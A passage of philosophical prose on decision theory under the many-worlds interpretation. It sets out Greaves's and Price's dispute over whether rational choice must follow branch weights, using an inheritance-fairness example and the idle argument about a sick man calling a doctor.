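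Greaves has replied that dividing benefits among one's own successors is different from dividing them among other people, since all the successors are oneself. Price answers that decision theory concerns whatever a person cares about when choosing, regardless of which future people count as that person. He would also allow fairness to matter. For example, a parent might rather leave $1,000 to each of seven children than $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, although no child would do worse under the unequal will.

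These are good reasons to doubt that rationality alone forces anyone to follow the weights. But the alternatives give little guidance. Price mentions a rule that considers equally every outcome with any weight, and concedes that his suggestions fall well short of a complete policy. If recovery and death both have some weight whatever the sick man does, that rule gives him no reason to call the doctor, and the idle argument succeeds. Greaves points out that someone who comes to believe in many worlds can't put off the question until philosophers have settled it, because "inaction is impossible". Staying in bed without a doctor is also a choice, and it gives more weight to the branches in which he dies.
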